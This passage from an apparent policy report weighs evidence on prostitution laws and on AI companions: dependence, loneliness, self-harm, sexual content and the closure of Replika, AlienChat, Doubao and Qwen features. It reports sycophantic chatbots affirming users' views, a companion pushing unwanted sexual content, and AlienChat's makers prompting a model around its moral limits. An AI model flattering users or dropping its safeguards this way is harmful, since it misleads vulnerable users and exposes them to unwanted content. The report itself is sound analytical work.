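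The new estimates are less reassuring. Without the four countries, the estimated effect of a ban is 8.5 more rapes per 100,000 people, which is hard to believe when the average rate in the sample is 8.6. The estimate for liberal laws shrinks to a reduction of 2.2 and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Leaving out Sweden also removes the country with the longest experience of the Nordic model. Ireland and France, which also adopted the model, provide almost no data from after their reforms because the dataset ends in 2017.

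Changes in the legal definition of rape are another difficulty. The data scientist cites a 25% rise in recorded rapes after Sweden widened its definition in the early 1990s, and a 75% rise after it adopted a consent-based definition in 2018. Sweden also widened the definition in 2005, and Ireland did so around the time of its ban on buying sex. Gao and Petrova reply that their controls for country and year largely deal with this, but it isn't clear that they can. The country control removes differences between countries that stay constant over time, and the year control removes changes that all countries share. Neither removes the effect of one country redefining rape within a few years of changing its prostitution law.

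Some of the data scientist's criticism is weaker. Gao and Petrova's "Year 2+" variable covers the second year after a reform and every later year. Researchers often group later years in this way, but the data scientist argues that the variable is miscoded and replaced it with one for the second year alone. This made the later years under the new law part of the baseline, so the very different result means little.

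Police figures can also measure the wrong thing. Before the Swedish paper, Ciacci worked on a study of strip clubs and sex crime in New York. In *No, this paper on strip clubs and sex crimes was never gonna get retracted* (2023), a former police officer who had been a custodian of the study's data argues that they cannot measure sex crime at all. By this account, the researchers and the journal's editors thought the data were merely noisy and the critics were exaggerating the problem. Random noise usually makes a real effect harder to detect, but data that measure the wrong thing can show an effect that doesn't exist.

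### Legal prostitution and trafficking

Opponents of legalisation often rely on *Does Legalized Prostitution Increase Human Trafficking?* (Cho, Dreher and Neumayer, 2013). Cho and colleagues describe two opposing effects. Legalisation probably makes the market bigger, which means more trafficked workers if their share of the market stays the same (the scale effect). But that share may fall, because a business that can operate legally would risk its legal status by using trafficked workers (the substitution effect). To find out which effect is larger, they compared up to 150 countries and found more reported trafficking into those where prostitution was legal.

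"Does Legalized Prostitution Increase Human Trafficking?" measures trafficking with a UN score from 0 to 5, based on reports by 113 institutions between 1996 and 2003. Each country has one score for the whole period, so the study can't show that trafficking rose after any country changed its law. Countries with legal prostitution may also attract traffickers for other reasons, and statistical controls can account only for those that researchers know about and can measure.

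The score also depends on how hard each country looks for victims. The Dutch Rapporteur's *Does legalised prostitution generate more human trafficking?* (2013), from the Netherlands' official trafficking monitor, distinguishes victims known to some agency from those nobody has found. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one country has 1,000 victims and finds 300 of them, while another has 1,500 and finds 150. The first country has fewer victims but appears to have twice as many. The Rapporteur concluded that statistics could not yet show whether legalisation increases trafficking.

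This error probably differs between countries. Officials can inspect brothels where prostitution is legal, and may find victims there. Victims and buyers may be less willing to help the police where it is a crime (FREE Policy Briefs, 2020). Both effects would make the recorded number of victims higher under legalisation, even if the true number were the same.

Weitzer (2025), in *Flawed research on the impact of law reform*, criticises this study and similar ones, and traces their influence on news reports, legislative debates and a Canadian court case. Weitzer's earlier essay, *Legalizing Prostitution*, gives the arguments in more detail. The question is about sex trafficking, but the trafficking totals also include forced labour and other kinds of exploitation. The UN had warned that its report did not count actual victims. Giving each country a single label also hides differences in law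 and enforcement. Some Australian states criminalise prostitution while others allow it, and some countries ban it but rarely enforce the ban.

Cho and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but they addressed part of this criticism in their original paper. They wrote that most victims of international trafficking end up in prostitution, which would make the total a fair stand-in for trafficking into prostitution. Weitzer cites the International Labour Organization, which puts forced commercial sex at 11% of cases. The two claims may not conflict, because the 11% appears to cover forced labour in general, including people who never crossed a border. Detection is a more serious problem, and better categories would not fix it. Cho and colleagues conceded that hard evidence on the question might be impossible to find.

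Weitzer prefers case studies, but his have a similar weakness. He notes that Germany liberalised its law in 2002 and that recorded sex trafficking cases there fell from 1,016 in 2000 to 482 in 2014. He admits that arrests don't necessarily follow the true number of crimes, and a fall could also mean that the police were investigating less. *New Research Reveals Studies Linking Prostitution to Sex Trafficking are Fatally Flawed* (2025), a press release from the ESPLER Project, a sex workers' advocacy group, promotes his critique as confirmation of what advocates have long seen. His objections undermine the claim that legalisation increases trafficking, but they don't establish that legalisation reduces it.

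### Rhode Island and the Dutch street zones

In 1980 Rhode Island's legislature rewrote its prostitution law, mainly to get street cases through the courts faster, and deleted the words that made selling sex a crime in itself. Hardly anyone understood this until 2003, when a judge's decision in effect made indoor sex work legal. The state banned it again in 2009. Cunningham and Shah's *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution* uses the years between 2003 and 2009 as a natural experiment. Legislators often change a law because a problem is growing, which makes it hard to separate the law's effect from the trend. Rhode Island's change is much less likely to have been a response to a trend, because surviving members of the legislature say they did not mean to legalise anything.

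Cunningham and Shah compared Rhode Island with other states. One of their comparisons used a weighted mix of states, the same kind of comparison that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used for deepfake sites. Cunningham and Shah found that the indoor market grew. From 2004 to 2009 there were 824 (31%) fewer reported rapes and 1,035 (39%) fewer cases of gonorrhoea among women than the comparison predicted. These figures cover the whole population, not only sex workers.

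The main weakness is that the change happened in only one state. If something else unusual happened in Rhode Island after 2003, its effects could be mistaken for effects of the decision. Researchers can run the same calculation for states without such a change to see how often a gap this large appears by chance, but that does not rule out another cause in Rhode Island. Cunningham and Shah also had no data on the street market.

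Sex workers who no longer fear arrest should report rape to the police more often, which would push the number up, so greater willingness to report is unlikely to explain the fall. The cause is still uncertain. Indoor businesses may have invested in security, police may have had more time for other crimes, or some men may have paid for sex instead of committing rape. The last explanation is the theory behind Ciacci's paper, but the Rhode Island result doesn't prove it.

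*Street Prostitution Zones and Crime* (Bisschop, Kastoryano and van der Klaauw, 2017) covers the 25 largest Dutch cities, nine of which opened zones where street sex work was legal. Recorded sexual abuse and rape fell by about 30 to 40% in the first two years after a zone opened, compared with the other cities. Because the zones opened in different cities at different times, a single local event is less likely to explain the result.

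The study of legal street-work zones also has weaknesses. The cities chose whether and when to open a zone. If they did so when street crime was unusually bad, some of the fall in crime might have happened anyway. A zone also brings police supervision to one known place, so the estimate combines the effects of legality and supervision. The study covers only street work, which is a small and unusually dangerous part of the trade.

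Researchers have used similar comparisons to study brothel closures in Indonesia, licensing, and the closure of advertising sites. But a comparison group doesn't protect against mistakes in the code. Reviewers missed the error in Ciacci's paper, and outsiders found it only by rerunning the analysis, so any grade for these studies should be open to change.

### Grading the findings

In this report, a finding is **well supported** if it comes from a credible comparison with places that did not change their law and no known objection is strong enough to reverse it. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the exact size may be wrong, and the result may not hold elsewhere. A **disputed** finding remains published but faces an unresolved objection that could overturn it. A **withdrawn** finding is one that its authors or publisher have retracted, and it should not count as evidence for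 either side.

| Finding | Source | Main reason for the grade | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's ban on buying sex raised rape by 44 to 62% | Ciacci's 2024 paper | Overlapping controls produced the estimate | Withdrawn |
| Results of "Prostitution and Violence" on Sweden | Perrotta Berlin and colleagues | Coding error, results impossible to replicate | Withdrawn |
| In Europe, bans raise rape and liberal laws reduce it | Gao and Petrova | Unexplained data gaps and changing definitions of rape | Disputed |
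| Legal prostitution increases trafficking | Cho and colleagues | A snapshot of reported cases | Disputed |
| Rhode Island's indoor market grew after decriminalisation | Cunningham and Shah | Unplanned change, compared with other states | Well supported |
| Reported rape and gonorrhoea fell in Rhode Island | Cunningham and Shah | Same design, but only one state and an uncertain cause | Well supported in direction |
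| Recorded sexual violence fell in Dutch cities that opened street zones | Bisschop, Kastoryano and van der Klaauw | Several cities and dates, though cities chose to take part | Well supported for the first two years |

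## What harm do AI companions do to their users?

In experiments lasting a few weeks, chatbots have had small effects on the average adult. They can relieve loneliness for a while and make people want more of an AI's company, but most trials have found little change in mental health. The claim that companions drive people to suicide or into delusions is based on individual cases. Very few researchers have studied erotic use separately, and the experiments have not included younger teenagers, whom lawmakers most want to protect.

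The evidence comes from experiments, correlational studies, and interviews or news reports. In an experiment, researchers assign people to groups at random, so a later difference between the groups is probably an effect of the product. A correlational study records what people choose to do and how they fare. An interview or news report shows that something can happen, but not how often. Many of the results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. A fall in loneliness of 0.1 SD is small. It would move someone from being lonelier than 50% of people to being lonelier than 46%.

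### Emotional dependence

The best experimental evidence of a possible harm concerns attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They directly adjusted the internal workings of one language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

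On scales from 0 to 100, people who used a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used a cold one. They also felt 10 points better understood and were 6 points keener on AI companionship in future. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

Of all participants, 23% showed signs of a pattern known from addiction, wanting something more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters instead of politics.

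The trial didn't measure whether people found it hard to cut down their use or neglected other parts of their lives, so these signs aren't enough to show emotional dependence. It shows that a provider can increase attachment by changing how a model talks. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak. Letting the chatbot draw on earlier conversations made little difference, which is surprising because many providers charge for memory.

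OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length with ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spoke to it ended up slightly less dependent than people who typed (coefficients of −0.07 and −0.11 for the two voices). But this result is adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, and the voices made people use it for longer. Adjusting for something the experiment changed can distort the comparison.

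More alarmingly, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it by the end of the study. This is only a correlation, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk, and someone growing attached would naturally talk for longer. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, so the result is weak evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

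Personal conversation increased reliance on the chatbot by about 9 points out of 100 in the British trial, but slightly reduced dependence in the ChatGPT trial. This may be because the British control group had to discuss politics, while the ChatGPT control group could talk about anything, including their personal lives.

Chatbots can also start to replace friends as a source of advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which affirms whatever the user thinks, while others talked to a neutral chatbot, a challenging one, or none. People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to AI, but the sycophantic chatbot reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale (0.19 SD) compared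 with the neutral one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person next time, though they made that choice immediately afterwards.

The evidence on dependence that users can't break comes mostly from interviews. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users in November 2025. One said of being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, "I am not blind. I see that I am." Another, who generally defends AI, called it addictive for many people. The interviews can't show how common dependence is, because the researchers recruited in Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship, and people who have given it up are likely to leave those communities.

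Stigma can make the harm worse. One woman posted a screenshot of a conversation with her companion and received death and rape threats. Others told hardly anyone about their companions. A user who is ashamed of a companion may not ask for help with it.

### Loneliness and human contact

Many people who use AI companions are lonely, but that doesn't show that the companions made them lonely. In an invented example, 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely. Half of the lonely people download a companion app, compared with a tenth of everyone else, and the app has no effect on loneliness. Then 100 of the 180 users (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). In a survey, users would be more than four times as likely to be lonely, only because lonely people were more likely to download the app.

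Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed the same group of more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they report that people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated, according to a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, they found only the reverse, that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn stresses that chatbots may worsen loneliness. But the broader measure probably deserves more weight, so the study better supports the claim that lonely people turn to chatbots than the claim that chatbots make people lonelier.

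*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were heavily engaged at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. However, the study measured all three in the same follow-up survey. A man who turned to a chatbot after his friends moved away would fit the pattern just as well as one who neglected his friends for a chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that another study from the same Stanford laboratory found lower well-being among users with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. That could mean that companions harm isolated people, or that the unhappiest of them seek the most support.

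Random assignment avoids this problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, about half for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely and saw other people more often. Their mood and general well-being did not change. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among those who answered a final survey.

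Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help when they couldn't use AI. The result has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded many of the most attached users. In the sycophancy trial, by contrast, people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as before but enjoyed it slightly less than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

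Experiments also provide evidence of benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with a human stranger, on YouTube or doing nothing. The chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube and about as much as the stranger, according to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In a week-long version, loneliness fell among companion users, but it also fell by 10 points in the control group. UX Tigers, a design blog, attributes the control group's drop to the attention that comes with being in a study, which leaves a reduction of about 7 points due to the companion itself.

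Users report the same benefit. Almost a fifth of the 14,440 Replika reviews collected for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* mentioned loneliness, and those reviews averaged 4.73 stars, compared with 3.96 for the others. Disappointed users may have quit without writing a review.

Longer trials have had mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using Replika with playing word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could have missed a small effect. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores were not significantly better.

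In a University of British Columbia study, first-year students either texted a fellow first-year, texted a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal every day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot eased bad moods more than the journal did, but that only texting a person reduced loneliness. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts that reduction at about 9%.

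The clearest lasting benefit comes from a chatbot built to improve well-being. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used one had more positive feelings after six weeks than a control group (by 0.33 SD), and their loneliness fell faster. These results may not apply to an app designed to act as a girlfriend.

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
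| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 296 adults, 15 minutes | YouTube, or a human stranger | Better than YouTube, similar to a stranger |
| UBC | 296 students, 2 weeks | A journal, or texting a student | No better than a journal, worse than a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | University students, 6 weeks | Control group | Faster fall with the chatbot |
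| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | A colder chatbot | No significant difference in social health, which includes loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Text instead of voice | Slightly lower with voice, after adjusting for time spent |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 adults, 2 weeks | One day without AI | 0.10 SD lower after two weeks without AI |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the trials compared chatbots with different things. A chatbot can be better than YouTube, no better than a journal and worse than a person. Whether a companion helps depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. Dunn, who also worked on the UBC trial, points out that students have many chances to meet people and companions might be more valuable to isolated elderly adults. A rule that takes companions away could help users who have friends to call but hurt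 users without them. None of the trials lasted longer than six weeks, so they could all have missed slower effects.

### Self-harm and delusions

In 2024 a Florida teenager killed himself after months of intensive conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. Eom and colleagues cite reports of several other deaths linked to companions. These cases can reveal dangerous behaviour by a particular product, especially when the messages survive, but they can't show how many deaths companions cause. At 10 suicides a year per 100,000 people, an ordinary rate for a rich country, about 2,000 of Character.AI's 20 million users would kill themselves every year even if the platform had no effect.

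The trials are too small to settle the question. Suppose that 2,000 people used a companion for a month and none attempted suicide. By a standard statistical rule, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, or 30,000 people among 20 million users. Volunteers in a trial are also safer than ordinary users because researchers such as Kirk and colleagues monitor them throughout. Studies of social media can cover more people. The title of HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) summarizes the findings of one such study. It used quasi-experiments, which imitate a trial without random assignment, so the distress may have had other causes.

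AI companions could plausibly reinforce delusions, because a chatbot knows only what the user tells it about their life and may repeat a false belief back to them instead of questioning it. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees spoke of "AI-guided delusions". In Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophancy trial, which partly tests this idea, three weeks of affirmation did not measurably reduce people's intellectual humility or make them rate themselves further above the average person. But the participants were a cross-section of Americans, and the danger may be confined to a few people who are already unwell.

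Claims that companions prevent suicide need the same caution. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that they can, but a user who credits a chatbot with saving their life can't know what would have happened without it. A better study would compare the conversations of users who had a crisis with the conversations of similar users who did not, and adjust for their earlier mental health. Providers hold these conversations, so a government that wants such a study would probably have to require them to give researchers access.

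### Sexual content and minors

Some users receive unwanted sexual messages. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues was using Nomi to work through difficult emotions when the companion began displaying a sexual fetish. Nothing the user tried would stop it, and they deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Another user had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning. Users also complained about filters. One filter reacted to a conversation about female sexual health, and a ChatGPT user felt punished when the chatbot's tone changed after they expressed a feeling. A law that requires stricter filters will probably reduce complaints about unwanted sexual messages but increase complaints about filtering.

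All of these people were adults. Only about 5% of the British teenagers in McStay's survey gave romance or sex as a reason for using companions. But a companion may become sexual without being asked, and the 5% figure doesn't measure how often teenagers experience that. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that some fringe sites try to attract young users, but its reporting doesn't show how many visit them.

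No ethics committee would let researchers expose children to sexual chat, so lawmakers will never have an experiment showing how it affects them. They have restricted children's access to pornography without one. Researchers could still gather better evidence than anecdotes by testing apps with accounts that claim to belong to a 13-year-old, and by asking teenagers what chatbots have said to them.

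Sexual content may not be the most common risk. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support. The British plan to bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots would do little to limit such use.

There is almost no evidence on erotic use by adults. None of the trials above assigned anyone to erotic conversation. Among the 331 people in the Character.AI study who were still using chatbots a year later, about a dozen (under 4%) described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner. For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 users, mostly women, of an AI boyfriend on the Chinese app Soul. Many disliked how quickly it declared its love and used pet names. But the app's moderation made sexual subjects hard to raise, so the study provides little evidence about sexual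 use.

Nobody yet knows whether erotic chat makes a companion more harmful, less harmful or neither. A law that forbids explicit content for adults, but allows a chatbot to flatter them and claim to have feelings, would restrict the feature with the least evidence of harm. A provider could help answer the question by giving erotic features to a random half of consenting new adult subscribers and comparing the two groups' dependence and relationships after several months.

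### General assistants

A third of the people in the British trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an AI designed for companionship. A law limited to companion apps would not cover most of this use, or most of the use among McStay's teenagers. It would also not cover the products that researchers have mainly tested, because the trials of attachment, sycophancy and two weeks without AI all concerned general-purpose models or ordinary assistants.

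Dedicated apps may still do more harm per user, which would be a reason for stricter rules. In the ChatGPT trial, people who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent, though they may already have been more prone to attachment. A legislature could avoid defining a companion app by regulating how chatbots behave. For example, a rule about chatbots that claim to have feelings could apply to both Replika and ChatGPT.

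### Harm to other people

AI companions harm some people who never use them, such as those whose pictures users upload to companion apps. Someone who discovers a sexual imitation of themselves has been wronged whether or not the imitation changes how its user behaves, so the case for banning such imitations doesn't depend on trials that measure effects on users.

The same is true of a sexual character that imitates a real child. An invented child is a harder case, because there is no identifiable victim and there seems to be no good evidence on whether such role-play makes users more or less likely to abuse children.

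## What happens when a service is banned or withdrawn?

Bans and sudden closures have hurt people who were already selling or using the service. Infections rose among Indonesian sex workers after officials outlawed their trade. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users wrote as if a partner had died or left them. The Indonesian evidence covers five years, but researchers have tracked people who lost an AI companion for only the first few weeks, so nobody knows whether they end up worse off.

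### Brothel closures in Indonesia

In East Java, local officials unexpectedly criminalised sex work in one district but not in its neighbours. *Crimes against Morality* (Cameron, Seager and Shah, 2021) uses data on sex workers and their clients from before anyone expected the ban and from after it. It compares how worksites changed in the affected district with how they changed elsewhere.

Sexually transmitted infections among the women rose by 58%, as measured by biological tests rather than the women's own reports. The researchers trace the rise to condoms becoming harder to get and being used less often. An open brothel gives health workers a known place to hand out condoms. When it closes, women who keep selling sex elsewhere can lose that supply.

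Women who left sex work because of the ban earned less afterwards. They also had more trouble paying for their children's schooling, and their children were more likely to start working. Danaher and colleagues expected this harm when a ban takes an option away from someone who is poor.

A ban could still protect the wider public if it shrank the market permanently. In East Java, the market had recovered five years later, and Cameron and colleagues conclude that the risk of infection in the general population probably increased.

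Cameron and colleagues could not find about 30% of the women for the second survey. If healthy women were harder to find in the affected district than elsewhere, the estimate is too high. The researchers also looked for women who had left sex work, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The ban covered only one district, the same weakness as in the Rhode Island study, so here too the direction of the effect is well supported but its size is less certain.

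### Fear of the police

Enforcement can harm sex workers even where condoms are easy to get. In *Associations between sex work laws and sex workers’ health*, Platt, Grenfell and colleagues (2018) reviewed research from 1990 to May 2018 on how laws and policing affect sex workers. In the combined results of nine studies, sex workers who had experienced repressive policing, such as arrest, extortion or removal from their workplace, had about three times the odds of suffering violence from clients or other people as those who had not. Their odds of having HIV or another sexually transmitted infection were nearly twice as high.

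Three times the odds of violence means less than three times the risk. If 20% of the women whom the police left alone suffered violence, three times the odds would mean that about 43% of the others did.

The interview studies in the review suggest why policing is linked to violence. Sex workers who fear the police move to more isolated places, have less time to judge a client and are reluctant to report an attack. But a woman who works on a dangerous street may meet more violent clients and more police, which would produce a link even if the policing did no harm. The interviews make it likely that policing explains part of the link, though probably not all.

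### Replika's users after the Italian order

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data immediately. It cited reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content on the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for everyone, including adults in other countries. Companions now answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject", even when the user was a subscriber who had paid for erotic role-play.

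De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit communities about Replika in January and February 2023. Posts rose from about 93 a day to 374, and negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, or from roughly 25% of all posts to 38%. There was no similar shift in early 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of erotic roleplay probably caused most of the change. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321.

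Posts containing phrases linked to poor mental health, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats this fivefold increase next to a claim of "first causal evidence" that changes to an app can harm mental health. The Reddit figures can't support that claim, and De Freitas and colleagues themselves call this part of their work correlational. Upset users are more likely to post, and the count leaves out the many Replika users who never wrote on Reddit. De Freitas and colleagues also read 100 of the posts concerning serious mental health problems. Only 34 explicitly described such problems, but 32 of those blamed the change to Replika.

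The causal evidence comes from an experiment in which 320 users of various companion apps only imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their grief at about 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for people told that nothing had changed. The rating was 39 if the company also offered to restore the old companion. An option to go back therefore reduces the expected grief but leaves most of it in place. People often predict their own feelings badly, so the ratings are a rough guide to how they would feel after a real loss.

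In another imagined update, the companion became more capable and could love hundreds of other users at the same time. Participants rated their grief at 40, compared with 14 when nothing changed. An update can therefore feel like a loss even when the engineers consider it an improvement. OpenAI had this problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. It restored GPT-4o for subscribers within days because users protested.

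On 24 March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to their old companions, including erotic role-play. In *AI*, the Italian Data Protection Authority (2025) announced a €5 million fine and a separate investigation into how Luka trained the underlying model. The authority lists an appeal against the fine as pending. According to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*, Replika had no age checks until the 2023 order, and the later ones still had several deficiencies. Adults worldwide had lost a feature for seven weeks, but the child protections the regulator had asked for were still incomplete two years later.

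### Prison for the makers of AlienChat

Chinese authorities went much further against AlienChat, an app that offered young people intimate companionship and emotional support. In April 2024, after a user complained, police arrested two people who ran the app, and the service stopped. According to the judgment, as reported by the newspaper 扬子晚报 in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), the app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for producing obscene material for profit.

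The defendants had connected the app to a foreign language model and written instructions to get around its moral limits. The court treated this as production, although they had not written the obscene messages themselves. 刘 (2026) reports in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* that the police referred the case as production, the prosecutors charged distribution, and the trial court convicted for production. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court settled on both offences and left the sentences unchanged.

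Examiners had sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats, or 29%, as obscene. All but nine of the users had at least one such chat. Sex was a large part of what paying customers did, but most of their chats were about something else, and the closure ended those too. The sample leaves out users who never paid, about four fifths of the total.

Prosecutors targeted only AlienChat's developers, but investigators also read intimate conversations of users who were not on trial. Users who had confided in AlienChat would have had good reason to worry about that. Customers can therefore fear the police even when the law does not punish them, and this fear might stop some of them from seeking help after a service closes.

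### When companies withdraw more than the law requires

China's national rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They forbid services that "induce emotional dependence". They also ban AI partners for minors, as Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports. Adults may still have AI companions, but Doubao and Qwen, general assistants from ByteDance and Alibaba with hundreds of millions of users, removed their custom characters for everyone.

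虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), a Chinese business report, explains why ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen withdrew their user-made characters. Users had created so many that the companies could hardly supervise them all, and even a character made as a tool could turn into a companion. Shutting down the whole feature was the cheapest way to avoid breaking the rules. Luka had made a similar choice in 2023. In both cases the authorities were concerned largely with minors or dependence, but the companies removed features for all adults too. Legislators considering a narrow rule should expect some providers to withdraw more than it requires, especially those for whom companionship is a small part of the business.

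The companies gave less than two weeks' notice of the closures. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that Qwen's users would lose their characters' settings and their past conversations. Doubao kept the data until 15 October and let users move characters to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app, but without the memory of old conversations. People who wanted to keep their chats had to copy them by hand.

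Li Linlin, 24, told the Associated Press that she cried for days and never got to say goodbye to her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years (*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, ABC News, 2026). Other users uninstalled the apps in protest or loaded their chat histories into other products to recreate the companion. These accounts don't show how most of Doubao's users reacted.

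Character.AI withdrew a service more gradually, and only from minors. In October 2025, facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in steps. Comparing teenagers just under 18 with those just over 18, before and after that date, could show how the restriction affected the younger group, provided the company knew their real ages.

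A year later, Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Adults could have lost their companions without any regulator's involvement. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform will continue under a new owner, though a court still has to hold a hearing on the sale.

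### Which harms come from the ban, and which from its suddenness?

The three-step test rules out applying the Indonesian infection figure to chatbots, but part of the mechanism may still apply. The ban cut women off from protection they had received through their workplace, while the trade continued. A large companion app may show a helpline number to a user who mentions suicide, or block scenes of sexual violence. A user who moves from that app to a site without such safeguards loses this protection as well as the companion.

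Longer notice reduces only the harm caused by suddenness. In East Java the ban itself probably did the worst damage, since the market was back five years later and the risk of infection still seemed higher than before. A few more months to prepare would have helped women look for other work, but it would not have supplied condoms to those who stayed in the trade once it was illegal.

The way Luka changed Replika probably added to users' distress. They got no warning, and learned of the new policy when a companion that had been affectionate the day before rejected them. The Reddit data end in February 2023, so they can't show whether the shock faded or did lasting harm.

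Qwen and Doubao could provide a better comparison, because both closed in the same month but only Doubao gave users three months of access to their data. If someone surveyed both groups a year later and Doubao's users had recovered better, that would be some evidence that a grace period helps. It would not be conclusive, because the two apps may attract different people and only Doubao's users could move their characters to a sister app.

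| Harm | Where it appeared | More likely cause | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More infections | East Java | The ban, while the trade continues illegally | Condoms and clinics that don't depend on brothels |
| Lost income | East Java | The ban, made worse by short notice | Financial support and time to find other work |
| Shock and a sense of rejection | Replika | Suddenness | Advance notice from the company, in its own name |
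| Lost conversations and settings | Qwen | Suddenness | An export tool and time to use it |
| Grief for the companion | Replika, Doubao, Qwen | The loss itself | Letting existing users stay, or support afterwards |
| Fear of exposure | A risk in the AlienChat case | Enforcement | Limits on reading users' chats |

### What an orderly closure needs

A provider that has to close a companion should announce a date and explain the reason outside the chat, so that users don't take the change as a rejection. No study shows how much notice is best. Two weeks seems too short for someone who has talked to a companion every day for two years, and three months, as with Doubao's data, is a reasonable starting point. The provider should also stop charging users. According to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), Character.AI's subscriptions kept renewing while the company looked for a buyer, even though the service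 might have shut down.

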